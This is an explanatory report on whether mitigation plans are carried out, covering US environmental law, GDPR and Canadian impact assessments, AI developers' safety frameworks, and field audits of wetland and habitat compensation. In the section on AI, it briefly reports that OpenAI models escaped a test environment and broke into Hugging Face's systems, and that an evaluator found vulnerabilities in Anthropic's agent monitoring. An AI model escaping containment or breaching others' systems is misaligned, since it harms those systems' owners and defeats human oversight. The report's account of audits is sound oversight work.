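# Enforcing AI mitigation plans after they are written and approved

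## Mitigation plans and where follow-through fails

A mitigation plan is a set of actions an organisation promises to take so that a project or system does less harm. Each action, called a mitigation measure, avoids, reduces or compensates for an identified harm. For example, a highway agency may promise to build a replacement wetland, a hospital to delete patient records after two years, or an AI company to block requests for help with biological weapons. Many rules now require such a plan before a project starts, but far fewer require anyone to check afterwards whether the measures were carried out. The follow-through gap is the difference between the measures an organisation promises and those it carries out.

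Mitigation plans appear in four kinds of document: environmental impact statements, data protection impact assessments, algorithmic impact assessments and AI developers' safety frameworks. The oldest kind dates from 1970 and the newest from 2023.

### The four documents

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US federal agency must prepare a detailed study called an environmental impact statement (EIS) before it takes an action with significant environmental effects, such as building a dam or permitting a mine. Other countries have equivalents. The agency that will decide on the project is responsible for the study, even where a private company wants to build. For decades, government-wide regulations told agencies what to write about reducing harm. *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011), from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House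 office that oversees NEPA, explained that an EIS had to compare possible mitigation measures. The record of decision, which announces the agency's choice, then had to name the measures the agency was adopting and any programme for monitoring and enforcing them. CEQ removed those regulations with an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, according to its *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*, and it has withdrawn the 2011 guidance. Agencies now write their own procedures, and the law firm Venable (2026) noted that some of these are labelled "nonbinding guidance".

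The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, writes the DPIA and must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. Often nobody else approves the DPIA, because a controller that judges its own measures sufficient needs no outside approval. The lawyer Thomas Helbing says in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)* that the data protection officer only advises, and that the controller must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains despite the measures.

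An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) examines the risks and safeguards of an automated decision system, usually before anyone uses it. Canada's federal government requires one for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The department completes it at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and publishes the final results. The level determines which safeguards the department must add and who must approve the system. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at levels I and II need no approval, those at level III need approval from the department's deputy head, and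 those at level IV need approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. The developer writes, approves and revises these rules itself. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with a framework. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models. Nine set capability thresholds, which act as triggers, meaning conditions that make a measure due once they are met. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. A system card, which the developer publishes with a new model, reports on that model's tests, risks and safeguards. At OpenAI an internal group decides whether the safeguards suffice, and *Evaluating AI Providers'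 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the company's commitment to outside vetting of them as largely discretionary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic requires approval in some special cases from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure.

Many DPIAs and most safety frameworks are approved only by the organisation that wrote them. This isn't necessarily a defect, since that organisation knows the system best and no regulator could read every DPIA in Europe. But it means an outside reader may never have asked whether anyone could check the measures.

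### What a measure needs in order to reduce harm

A mitigation measure must meet five conditions: it is specific enough to check, it binds someone, someone carries it out, someone verifies that it was carried out, and it works and still fits the system.

A promise to "monitor for misuse" is unenforceable from the start because almost any activity would satisfy it. The Council on Environmental Quality asked agencies for measurable performance standards, a start date and a duration. But precise commitments also make it easier to identify when whoever wrote the plan has missed one. On its framework page, Anthropic (2026) lists a round of evaluations in 2024 that ended three days after a three-month deadline, which would not have been a breach if the framework had promised only "regular" evaluations.

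A mitigation measure is binding when a specific party must carry it out and some authority can act if that party doesn't. In environmental law, binding measures are usually conditions in a permit, grant or contract, because the Supreme Court has held that NEPA does not itself require agencies to mitigate. Plans often don't name the responsible party. The 2011 guidance cites panellists at a 2003 regional meeting who said that those responsible for monitoring mitigation were "rarely identified or easily held accountable".

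A mitigation measure is implemented if the organisation carries it out as written, and effective if it then reduces the harm. The two require different evidence. A site visit will confirm that a contractor planted the trees, but finding out whether the birds came back takes years and a count from before the work began. The Council on Environmental Quality therefore recommended monitoring implementation and effectiveness separately, with baseline data collected in advance. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) observed that agencies did not always execute their plans, and that even when they did, they might not monitor the results or publish them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI between compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework,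 and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

A mitigation can fail because it was never carried out or because it doesn't work, and one can happen without the other. A filter may run on every request, as the company promised, while users get past it by rewording their requests. Another company may skip a promised test on a model that turns out to be harmless. The 2011 guidance put both kinds of failure under the heading "mitigation failure", which makes sense for an agency deciding whether to reopen its study. But the remedies differ, since a wetland that was never built calls for enforcement, while one that was built and then died needs a better design.

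Verification means checking whether an organisation carried out a measure, using evidence beyond the organisation's own statement. A third-party audit is verification by a body outside both the organisation and the regulator. Verification is especially needed because Homewood and colleagues find that the people who implement a safety framework know far more about compliance than everyone else, including senior managers and the board. Outside assessments of compliance could help close that gap, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

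A verified measure can become inadequate as the system changes. A human reviewer who checks fifty decisions a day is a real safeguard for a system that makes fifty a day, but offers little protection if the system starts making five thousand. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment, and possibly new measures, after a significant modification.

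All five conditions assume that a plan exists. An organisation without a plan can do the same harm as one that ignores its plan, but a missing plan is much easier to catch. The regulator can ask for the document, and under the GDPR its absence alone can bring a fine. An ignored plan still looks complete on file. Figures on how many organisations have written an assessment therefore don't measure the follow-through gap.

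Developers who control their own plans can also change what they promised. After its late evaluations, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six, saying that rushing had lowered their quality. That may well be right, but the timing that breached the old plan would satisfy the new one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. These are first estimates. A language model did the initial coding, Zhu reviewed part of it, and no second person coded the changes independently.

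### One project, several compliance rates

The conditions also explain why published compliance figures are so hard to compare. In an invented example, a project's plan contains 100 measures, and the permit turns 80 of them into conditions. The developer carries out 50 of those 80 and no other measures, and 30 of the 50 work.

| Calculation | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | Promises that became binding |
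| 50 of 80 | 62.5% | Binding conditions that the developer carried out |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | Promises that the developer carried out |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | Completed measures that worked |
| 30 of 80 | 37.5% | Binding conditions that reduced harm |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | Promises that reduced harm |

The developer's lawyer will put the follow-through rate at 62.5%, counting only the 80 measures that someone had a duty to carry out. A resident who dropped her objection because of the 100 promises will put it at 50%, or at 30% if she judges by results. Both positions are defensible. The follow-through gap here is 50 measures, the difference between the 100 the plan promised and the 50 the developer carried out.

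Verification adds another rate. Suppose an inspector visits 40 of the 80 conditions and finds 30 in place. The reported 75% is accurate for the sample but too high for the whole project, perhaps because developers find it hardest to skip the conditions that are easiest to visit. All of these rates also give every measure equal weight, so a developer could complete the 50 cheapest measures and leave out the most important one.

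### Why effort weakens after approval

Before approval, applicants have a strong incentive to promise mitigation measures, because promises are easy to make and can help win approval. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency that commits to enough mitigation to bring a project's effects below the level of significance may issue a "mitigated finding of no significant impact" instead of preparing a full environmental impact statement (EIS).

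Canada's scoring rule creates the same incentive. A department whose mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points gets 15% off its raw risk score. For example, a system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53%, which is level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II, and under the 2023 rules it no longer needs the deputy head's approval. At the design stage, many of the mitigation answers can only describe intentions. A second assessment before launch is meant to check the answers against the system as built, but the same department fills it in.

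After approval, each mitigation measure takes the applicant's money or staff time and brings no further permission in return. The officials who reviewed the plan have moved on to other applications. Money may also run short even when an agency intends to follow through. The Council on Environmental Quality accepted that agencies could not always identify funds in future budgets, but it treated a commitment to seek funding as essential. Agencies also lose leverage as the project moves ahead. The Council's guidance advised them to consider remedies for failed mitigation while a federal decision on the project was still pending. Once no decisions remained, an agency could still enforce the conditions in a permit, but if a promise had never become a condition, the guidance mainly suggested using the failure to inform future studies.

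No outside body approves a safety framework, so the closest equivalent to approval is the launch of a model. Before launch, an unfinished safeguard can delay the release, at least in principle. Afterwards, the staff who built the safeguard have the next model to work on, and a strict filter keeps using computing power and turning away some legitimate customers.

Applicants can still have reasons to follow through. A mining company that will need another permit next year has reason to honour this year's conditions, and a developer may fear for its reputation. Expecting a check also seems to help. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they anticipated an audit. Follow-through is weakest when the applicant won't need another approval and nobody will check compliance.

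### What AI adds

AI models and their uses change within months, and mitigation plans change with them, whereas a measure that suited a dam at approval will probably still suit it decades later. Anthropic's first framework was in force for thirteen months. Between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the company put four versions into effect, 3.0 to 3.3, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists a 3.4. Some of these revisions were small clarifications, but anyone checking compliance still has to establish which version applied on the day in question, and whether the safeguard belonged to the model now in use or to its predecessor.

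The other difficulty is that many AI safeguards leave no trace outside the company, such as software that monitors AI agents working on internal systems, limits on what those agents may do, and the handling of alarms. A replacement wetland is easier to verify because anyone with a map can find out whether it exists. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, which reveals how a model responds but little about the systems around it.

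Outside evaluators began inspecting AI developers' systems from the inside only in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend running the assessments continuously, given the pace of change, so that evaluators can test whether earlier fixes still work.

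## When a promised measure becomes a legal duty

A procedural duty governs how an agency reaches a decision, for example by requiring it to study a project's effects and publish the findings. A substantive duty limits what the agency may decide, however good its study is. The Endangered Species Act imposes a substantive duty by requiring federal agencies to ensure that nothing they authorise, fund or carry out is likely to jeopardise an endangered species. The Department of Transportation Act also imposes one, allowing the government to put a transport project through a public park only if no prudent and feasible alternative exists and the project includes all possible planning to minimise the harm. NEPA's duties are procedural, so an agency that has written an excellent EIS has done what the Act itself requires, even if it never carries out the mitigation measures in it.

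### The ski resort at Sandy Butte

The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied to the US Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an EIS comparing five levels of development. It concluded that the resort itself would do little damage, but that the building and traffic it brought to the valley would do much more. Smoke from wood stoves and fireplaces already threatened to push the valley's air below state standards, and each level of development would make it worse. New buildings would also take winter range from the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%.

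Okanogan County and the state controlled most of the measures that could prevent this damage, such as limits on wood stoves and the rezoning of deer habitat. The Forest Service called its proposed measures conceptual and said it would make them more specific later. In 1984 it decided to permit a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time. Four organisations challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court agreed with them that NEPA obliges agencies to mitigate harm and therefore to include a complete mitigation plan in the EIS. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Its argument has six premises:

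1. NEPA pursues a broad environmental policy by making agencies prepare a detailed statement of a project's effects, including the harm they cannot avoid.
2. The statement works by informing people. The agency has to consider the harm before it commits itself, and the public and other governments learn of it in time to respond.
3. The Act prescribes this process and leaves the result to the agency. Once the Forest Service had properly assessed the harm, it could have approved the resort even at the cost of the entire deer herd.
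4. An EIS must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, because nobody can judge how serious a harm is without knowing whether a small expense would fix it.
5. Discussing a measure is different from adopting one. If an agency could not act without a finished plan, NEPA would be dictating results after all.
6. In this case other governments had authority over the valley, and it would make no sense to stop the Forest Service from acting until they had decided what to do.

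The Court concluded that NEPA requires neither mitigation nor a complete plan for it. This conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which the Court had already treated as law in decisions of 1978 and 1980. It is hard to accept that premise and still find a duty to mitigate in the Act. The sixth premise applies only to measures outside the agency's control, but the Court relied more on the fifth, so the ruling also covers measures an agency could carry out itself.

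Methow Recreation still had to meet the obligations that the Forest Service wrote into its permit. No stage of construction would count as complete until the Forest Service accepted the new planting. The company had to follow an approved erosion plan, get written approval before using pesticides to control plants and pests, and fit spark screens to open fireplaces. The Forest Service had also recommended limiting the number of fireplaces and wood stoves in the valley, but that was up to the county.

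### Forecasts that assume mitigation

The part of the appeals court's ruling about accuracy is harder to dismiss. The Forest Service had relied on mitigation when it predicted a minor effect on the deer, and the court objected that nobody had yet developed the measures, let alone assessed whether they would work. A forecast that assumes mitigation may be false if nobody is required to mitigate. The Forest Service had even written that rezoning was "essential and will occur", although it had no power to rezone the land.

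Suppose a herd would lose 10% of its animals if the county rezones and 40% if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected loss is 25%. An environmental impact statement that gives only the 10% figure describes the project with rezoning that may never happen, so a resident who reads it and decides not to object is relying on wrong information.

After the Forest Service finished the EIS, it signed a memorandum with the county and two environmental agencies that committed various parties to mitigation. The appeals court found that this gave "no assurance whatsoever" that anyone would achieve the memorandum's vague objectives. The Supreme Court answered in a footnote that because NEPA does not require mitigation, it does not require agencies to obtain assurances that third parties will mitigate. This explains why the Forest Service didn't have to secure the rezoning, but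 not why it could predict the rezoning so confidently. An agency can meet a purely procedural duty by publishing forecasts with and without the measure and saying how likely the measure is. The objection is therefore a good argument for honest forecasts, but it doesn't establish a duty to mitigate.

Challenging a forecast in court has since become harder. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to give substantial deference to agencies' reasonable conclusions in NEPA reviews, as the Council on Environmental Quality recounts in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

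### Approval that depends on the promise

Mitigation matters even more when an agency uses it to avoid writing an EIS. The agency instead writes a shorter study, called an environmental assessment, and issues a mitigated finding of no significant impact, concluding that its promised measures will leave no significant effects.

For example, a highway agency finds that a road would destroy 20 acres of wetland, a significant loss. It promises 20 acres of new wetland and issues a mitigated finding. If nobody builds the new wetland, the road has a significant effect that the agency never examined in an EIS. An EIS would have given the public a full account of the damage and the alternatives before the decision, even if the wetland were still lost. The agency's promise was its legal reason for skipping the EIS. The Council on Environmental Quality accepted in 2011 that failed mitigation "calls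 into question the basis" for such a finding, though it did not require agencies to start the review again.

In 1981 the Council suggested that mitigation measures developed during an assessment did not remove the need for an EIS. Thirty years later it endorsed mitigated findings because, although NEPA cannot force an agency to reduce harm, the prospect of a shorter review can persuade one to do so. The public gives up a full study for a less harmful project, which may be a good exchange if the agency keeps its promise.

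### The 2011 guidance and the rules that followed

The Council's 2011 guidance explained how agencies could make such promises enforceable. An agency should commit only to measures it had the legal authority to secure and could reasonably expect to pay for. It should list them in its decision document and then write them into permits, grants or contracts, along with the responsible party and, where the law allowed, a penalty clause. If the agency relied on a measure outside its jurisdiction, it should identify who had the authority and consider what would happen if nobody carried the measure out. This would have met much of the appeals court's objection in the Sandy Butte case.

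The Council applied similar reasoning to funding. An agency that could foresee a shortage of funds for a measure was to disclose it and assess the effects of going without the measure. The project could then proceed, unless the measure supported a mitigated finding or was required by another law. If the agency had not disclosed the risk and the money ran out, it was to hold the project until it found funds or assessed the shortfall.

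The Council on Environmental Quality's regulations already provided for monitoring after an environmental impact statement. In its guidance, the Council now asked agencies to monitor after mitigated findings of no significant impact too, in important cases. It left agencies to judge which cases were important, considering factors such as human health, protected species and the level of public interest. A permit holder could do its own monitoring under clear oversight, but the lead agency kept ultimate responsibility. The Council also encouraged agencies to publish monitoring reports without waiting for a request. But the guidance itself was "not legally enforceable".

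In 2024 the Council put some of it into a regulation. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains in *CEQ Finalizes Highly Anticipated NEPA Phase 2 Rule* that any measure supporting a finding of no significant impact had to be enforceable, and that the agency had to identify the authority for enforcing it, such as a permit condition. Agencies could still approve projects with unenforceable measures if they did not count those measures when judging whether the effects were significant. According to the Council's training slides, *BPRI Final Rule Slides May 2024* (2024), the rule also extended the requirement for a monitoring and compliance plan to some projects with a full environmental impact statement.

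The 2024 regulation lasted less than a year. CEQ's authority to bind other agencies rested on President Carter's 1977 executive order, which a later president could revoke at any time. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that CEQ had no power to issue binding NEPA regulations, as Venable notes, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. CEQ's interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), took effect that April. It removed the regulations, first issued in 1978, that had shaped federal mitigation for more than four decades.

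The Council withdrew a set of documents on 29 June 2026 that probably included the 2011 guidance. It will review the withdrawn documents and may reissue them, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026).

The Act remains, and agencies probably still have to discuss mitigation in an EIS, because the Supreme Court derived that requirement from the Act as well as from the regulations. But no government-wide regulation now requires the measures behind a mitigated finding to be enforceable. The Council has offered agencies a template for their own procedures, and the law firm King & Spalding notes that its definition of mitigation does not mention enforceable or mandatory measures. Agencies may also leave themselves room to depart from whatever they adopt, as the Energy Department did in its 2025 procedures, according to the Harvard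 Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). The law professor Dan Farber writes in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that the past three years have "dramatically weakened" the Act. That seems right for mitigation, although the Act was never strong on this point.

### California's monitoring programmes

The California Environmental Quality Act, the state's counterpart to NEPA, requires an agency that approves a project with required mitigation measures to adopt a programme for monitoring or reporting on them at the same time. The programme is meant to ensure that the measures are carried out during the project.

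One such programme covers repairs to the Friant-Kern Canal. The federal Bureau of Reclamation and a local agency, the Friant Water Authority, share responsibility for the project, so both federal and state law apply. The first three rows below come from the state programme in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Friant-Kern Canal Middle Reach Capacity Correction Project Mitigation Monitoring and Reporting Program* (2020). The last row comes from a shorter table of federal commitments in the same document.

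| Measure, shortened | Responsible party | Timing | Monitoring or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign an agreement with the regional air district to fund emission cuts that offset nitrogen oxides from construction | Both agencies | Before, during and after construction | Reports under the agreement, expected to cover each machine's type, engine and hours of use |
| Survey for rare plants and mark off any found, with a 50-foot buffer | Both agencies and the project biologist | Before construction | Checks that the markings are adequate and that construction stays outside them |
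| Write and follow a wildlife management plan, and train workers before ground-breaking | Both agencies, the contractors and the project biologist | Before, during and after construction | Survey reports, training sign-in forms, monitoring forms and photographs |
| If surveys detect kit foxes, install two artificial dens for each known den destroyed | Both agencies | After construction | The federal table has no such column |

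An inspector can check whether the workers had their wildlife training by asking for the sign-in forms listed in the table's last column. For the fox dens, the table gives a responsible party and a time but requires no record, and the text describes the dens as temporary and unmonitored.

A programme like this doesn't fix vague wording. One air-quality measure in the state table calls for recycling construction debris "to the maximum extent feasible", so a contractor who recycles very little can claim that more wasn't feasible. The programme also doesn't make monitoring independent. The Friant Water Authority wrote the state measures, shares responsibility for carrying them out, and must ensure that the monitoring takes place.

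If an agency drops a measure, opponents of the decision can sue. A California court can void all or part of an approval, suspend work on the project, or order the agency to take specific steps to comply. An agency may still delete an earlier measure, but a state appeals court held in *Napa Citizens for Honest Government v. Napa County Board of Supervisors* (2001) that it must give a legitimate reason and support it with substantial evidence. Under NEPA alone, opponents would instead have to find a fault in how the agency studied the project.

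### Five ways to make a promise enforceable

A written promise can become enforceable through a permit, a contract, a statute, a consent order or the law on deception. These routes differ mainly in who can act on a breach and how easily the organisation can change its promise.

A permit condition gives the agency that issued the permit direct authority over the project, as at Sandy Butte. In the canal programme, if surveys find plants protected under state law, the agencies may not harm them without a permit from the state wildlife department. But permit conditions are effective only if they can be enforced. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder argues in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that a bill now before Congress would freeze the terms of a project's federal permits and make it almost impossible for the federal government to enforce them. In the letter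 *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026), the climate advocacy group C2ES Action supports the bill, which it expects to cut electricity prices and emissions. The group accepts that seventeen state attorneys general have raised "hard questions" about the bill, and it has commissioned its own legal analysis. If Bookbinder is right, a mitigation measure could remain in a federal permit even though the federal government had almost no way to enforce it.

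A contract term binds the parties that sign it. The canal agencies' agreement with the air district turns a promise to offset pollution into a contractual obligation that the district can enforce. A resident who breathes the exhaust usually can't enforce it, because she isn't a party to the contract. A funder can similarly make grant payments depend on the measure, but it has less leverage as it pays out the money.

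A statute or regulation applies whether or not the organisation agrees to it, and the organisation can't revise it. The canal's builders, for example, would have to follow the air district's dust rules even if the programme didn't list them. A statute can also require an organisation to follow a plan it wrote itself, as California's frontier AI law does with developers' safety frameworks.

A consent order usually settles a case in which a regulator has accused an organisation of breaking the law. The organisation agrees to specific measures, and a court or the regulator puts them into a binding order. If the organisation later ignores a measure, the regulator can act on that breach without proving the original accusation. The drawback is that a regulator normally can't get a consent order until it suspects a violation.

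Laws against deception can apply to promises that no authority approved. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about its products, including the safeguards it says they have. A published safety framework or privacy policy could therefore have legal consequences even if no statute required the company to write it. But the FTC has to show that the statement was misleading and that it mattered to consumers. This is difficult if the company promised only to "monitor for misuse", or if it openly changed its policy before departing from the original promise.

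## Whether environmental measures are carried out and work

A developer who wants to build houses in England usually needs planning permission from the local council, and the permission comes with legally binding conditions. Some of these protect wildlife, for example by requiring a new hedge or bat boxes on the walls. For *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) visited 42 recently built estates in the summer of 2024 and found 53% of the wildlife features that the developers had promised.

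### How many promised measures exist

The researchers collected each estate's planting plans, ecological reports and management plans, then walked every street and public green space. Two people visited 38 of the 42 estates, in case one missed something. They scored a dead tree as zero and an unhealthy one as a half.

| Feature | Promised | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in public spaces | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
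| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Areas of wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Log piles and similar shelters | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure depends heavily on trees, which make up 74% of the items the survey counted. Without them the rate falls to 34%. More than half of the remaining items are bird and bat boxes, and leaving those out as well raises the rate to 44%. The survey gave a bat box the same weight as a pond, so none of these figures measures how much of the promised benefit to wildlife was lost. But even ponds, the feature most often present, fell well short of the plans. Bird boxes are among the cheapest items on the list, so cost probably isn't the main reason three-quarters of them were missing.

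Chapman and colleagues chose the five council areas for their good online records, not at random, and left out estates that had no ecological features to check. When a meadow was missing, they couldn't always tell whether the developer had never sown it or a maintenance contractor had mown it away. The campaign group Wild Justice commissioned the report, although Chapman and colleagues say they had already produced the figures. The results were similar across councils and across small and large developers, so a few careless firms are unlikely to explain them.

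In Canada, a developer may damage fish habitat if the federal fisheries department authorises it, usually on condition that the developer creates or improves habitat elsewhere. In *Compliance with Fisheries Act Section 35(2) Authorisations*, Quigley and Harper audited a random sample of 52 authorisations from 1994 to 1997, 42% of all those issued in the period. Both worked for the department, so the audit was not independent, but the results reflected poorly on it. Compliance with the legal requirements ranged from 58% to 74%. In 86% of cases, the developer had destroyed more habitat than the authorisation allowed, created less than it required, or both.

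Of the Canadian projects, 67% caused a net loss of habitat area, and the average loss across all projects was 2,103 square metres. Quigley and Harper estimate that the average would have been 8,627 square metres without the department's involvement. If developers would have done the same damage anyway, the compensation made up for about three-quarters of it, even though it was poorly implemented.

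### When the records run out

Checking whether a measure exists is harder when the researcher can't inspect the site. Swenson (2012), in *Environmental Impact Statements in the Mining Industry*, a University of Oregon thesis, tried to trace the measures promised for the Thompson Creek Mine, an open-pit molybdenum mine in central Idaho. The mine's 1980 environmental impact statement listed 50 measures, and a second statement in 1999 added 12. Swenson searched government reports, permits, consultants' studies and press coverage for evidence of each measure, and interviewed ten people from the mine, its regulators and two conservation groups. He found evidence of 22 of the 50 earlier measures and 7 of the 12 later ones, or 47% overall.

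This is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many measures the mine carried out. Some were too vague for anyone to confirm, such as "minimum fencing" and "cooperation with enforcement agencies". Others probably weren't due yet, such as a cover of compacted volcanic rock and topsoil for the waste dump, which the company would probably build only when the dump closed.

Swenson found evidence that all seven measures on liquid waste were carried out, but only one of the eleven on vegetation and wildlife. The mine may have neglected wildlife, or regulators may have written more about water because acid drainage was their main concern. Nearly all the confirmations for the 1980 measures come from a single visit by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1992, which is thin evidence for thirty years of mining. Swenson chose the mine partly because earlier research had found its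 environmental forecasts wrong, so the mine may not be typical.

The thesis relied on records that regulators happened to keep. The US government had a system for collecting such records on wetlands, but it mostly didn't work. The Clean Water Act generally forbids filling a wetland without a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which can require the permit holder to create, restore or protect wetland in compensation. For *Wetlands Protection* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 152 of these permits in seven of the Corps' 38 districts. Of these, 89 required the holder to submit monitoring reports, but only 21 of those 89 files contained one. Only 15% of all 152 files contained evidence of an inspection.

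Inspections were rare partly because Corps policy made them a low priority. The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) describes procedures from 1999 that placed prompt permit decisions "above the line" and mitigation inspections "below the line". Staff were to finish the work above the line before starting any below it, and officials from several districts told the Council that they had more applications than they could review properly. The seven districts in GAO's audit reported that they took no enforcement actions over issued permits in fiscal year 2003 and negotiated with permit holders instead.

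Missing records don't prove that a wetland was never built. The National Research Council gathered eight field studies of whether permit holders had at least started the work. The share who had ranged from 28% in New Jersey to 100% in a study of 14 Ohio permits. In the largest study, which covered 345 permits in Indiana, 62% of the projects were complete, 20% were incomplete and 14% had never been attempted. The Council was reluctant to draw specific conclusions about the federal programme because some of the studies were old and some covered state schemes.

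Studies that check more than whether mitigation was started report lower success rates. Kihslinger (2008) cites a Michigan review in which only 29% of permits resulted in the required amount of mitigation. Hill, Kulz and colleagues (2013) report that success rates in earlier studies, measured by area, ranged from 18% to 69% and averaged about 48%. The definitions differ too much for that average to serve as a national compliance rate, but it casts doubt on the idea that permit holders usually deliver what they promise.

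### Meeting the permit without replacing the wetland

A permit holder can also meet every permit condition and still produce a poor wetland. The best evidence comes from California, where Ambrose, Callaway and Lee (2007), in *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects Permitted Under Clean Water Act*, examined 143 permit files from 1991 to 2002 and scored each for compliance with its mitigation conditions. For the 129 permits with a site to visit, they also scored the wetland's surroundings, water, physical structure and plant and animal life, and compared the results with those from 47 reference wetlands across the state.

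Permit holders complied fairly well. They fully met 73% of their conditions on average, and together delivered 417 of the 445 acres required. The permits had allowed damage to about 217 acres, so on paper California gained almost two acres for each one affected. But only 19% of the permits produced wetlands in optimal condition. Just over half produced sub-optimal wetlands, and about a quarter produced marginal or poor ones.

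These percentages imply that wetlands were often less than optimal even when every permit condition was met. About 57 permits met every condition, but only about 25 produced an optimal wetland. Up to 14 of the fully compliant permits may have had no site to inspect, for instance because they required only a payment. Even if all 14 are excluded, at least 18 permits met every condition without producing an optimal wetland.

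Ambrose and colleagues found that better compliance was weakly associated with better wetland condition. Compliance accounted for between 13% and 21% of the variation in condition, depending on how they measured compliance. Elsewhere in the report they write that there was "no relationship" between the two, which overstates how weak the association was. Whether a permit holder delivered enough acres barely predicted the wetland's condition.

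The study's compliance rate is probably too high, because Ambrose and colleagues could find only 257 of the 429 files they looked for and excluded 13 of those for possible compliance problems, such as damage with no mitigation at all. They also had no measurements of the wetlands that developers had destroyed. If those wetlands were already in poor condition, a sub-optimal replacement might have been a fair exchange. The researchers think a net loss of wetland function is probable, but say their study can't settle the question.

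They mostly blame the permits, in which regulators set conditions for plants but paid too little attention to water, which largely determines how a wetland works. The National Research Council cites a review of 110 California projects in which 72% measured vegetation, 22% measured water levels and flows, and 7% measured water quality. A permit holder could plant the right species and pass the inspection even if the site would neither store floodwater nor clean it.

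In 128 projects studied around Chicago, developers had destroyed 117 hectares of wetland and regulators had approved 144 hectares of replacement, an apparent gain of 27 hectares. The study found that 29 hectares of the replacement never became wetland and at least 99 were too wet or too dry. If those areas don't overlap, at most 16 hectares had suitable water.

Testing whether a replacement wetland is wet enough can lead builders to make it too wet. Permit holders often had five years or less to show that a site was wet enough, and a run of dry years could make a sound wetland fail. Builders protected themselves by making sites wetter than the ones they replaced. The National Research Council reports that in many parts of the country the result was a permanent pond in place of land that had flooded only occasionally. These ponds could pass the test but did not replace the lost habitat.

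A companion study in Canada, Quigley and Harper's *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss*, measured whether compensation habitat was as productive as the habitat it replaced. It randomly selected 16 projects and compared the damaged and compensation areas with undisturbed sites. Only 37% of the projects avoided a net loss of productivity, a figure that Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Public report on the Fisheries Protection Program monitoring efforts* repeats. Poor implementation was part of the reason, since the failing projects had on average created less habitat than they destroyed. The Canadian result is therefore weaker evidence than the California result that a measure can fail even when fully implemented.

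Mines have had similar problems with water quality. Swenson cites a 2006 study by the engineer Jim Kuipers and the geochemist Ann Maest, who compared forecasts with results at 25 mines. All 25 had predicted they would meet water quality standards, but 19 broke them at some point. At 16 mines, measures meant to prevent this failed even though they had been put in place. An inspector checking only whether the measures were in place would have marked them as complete.

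### What has improved the results

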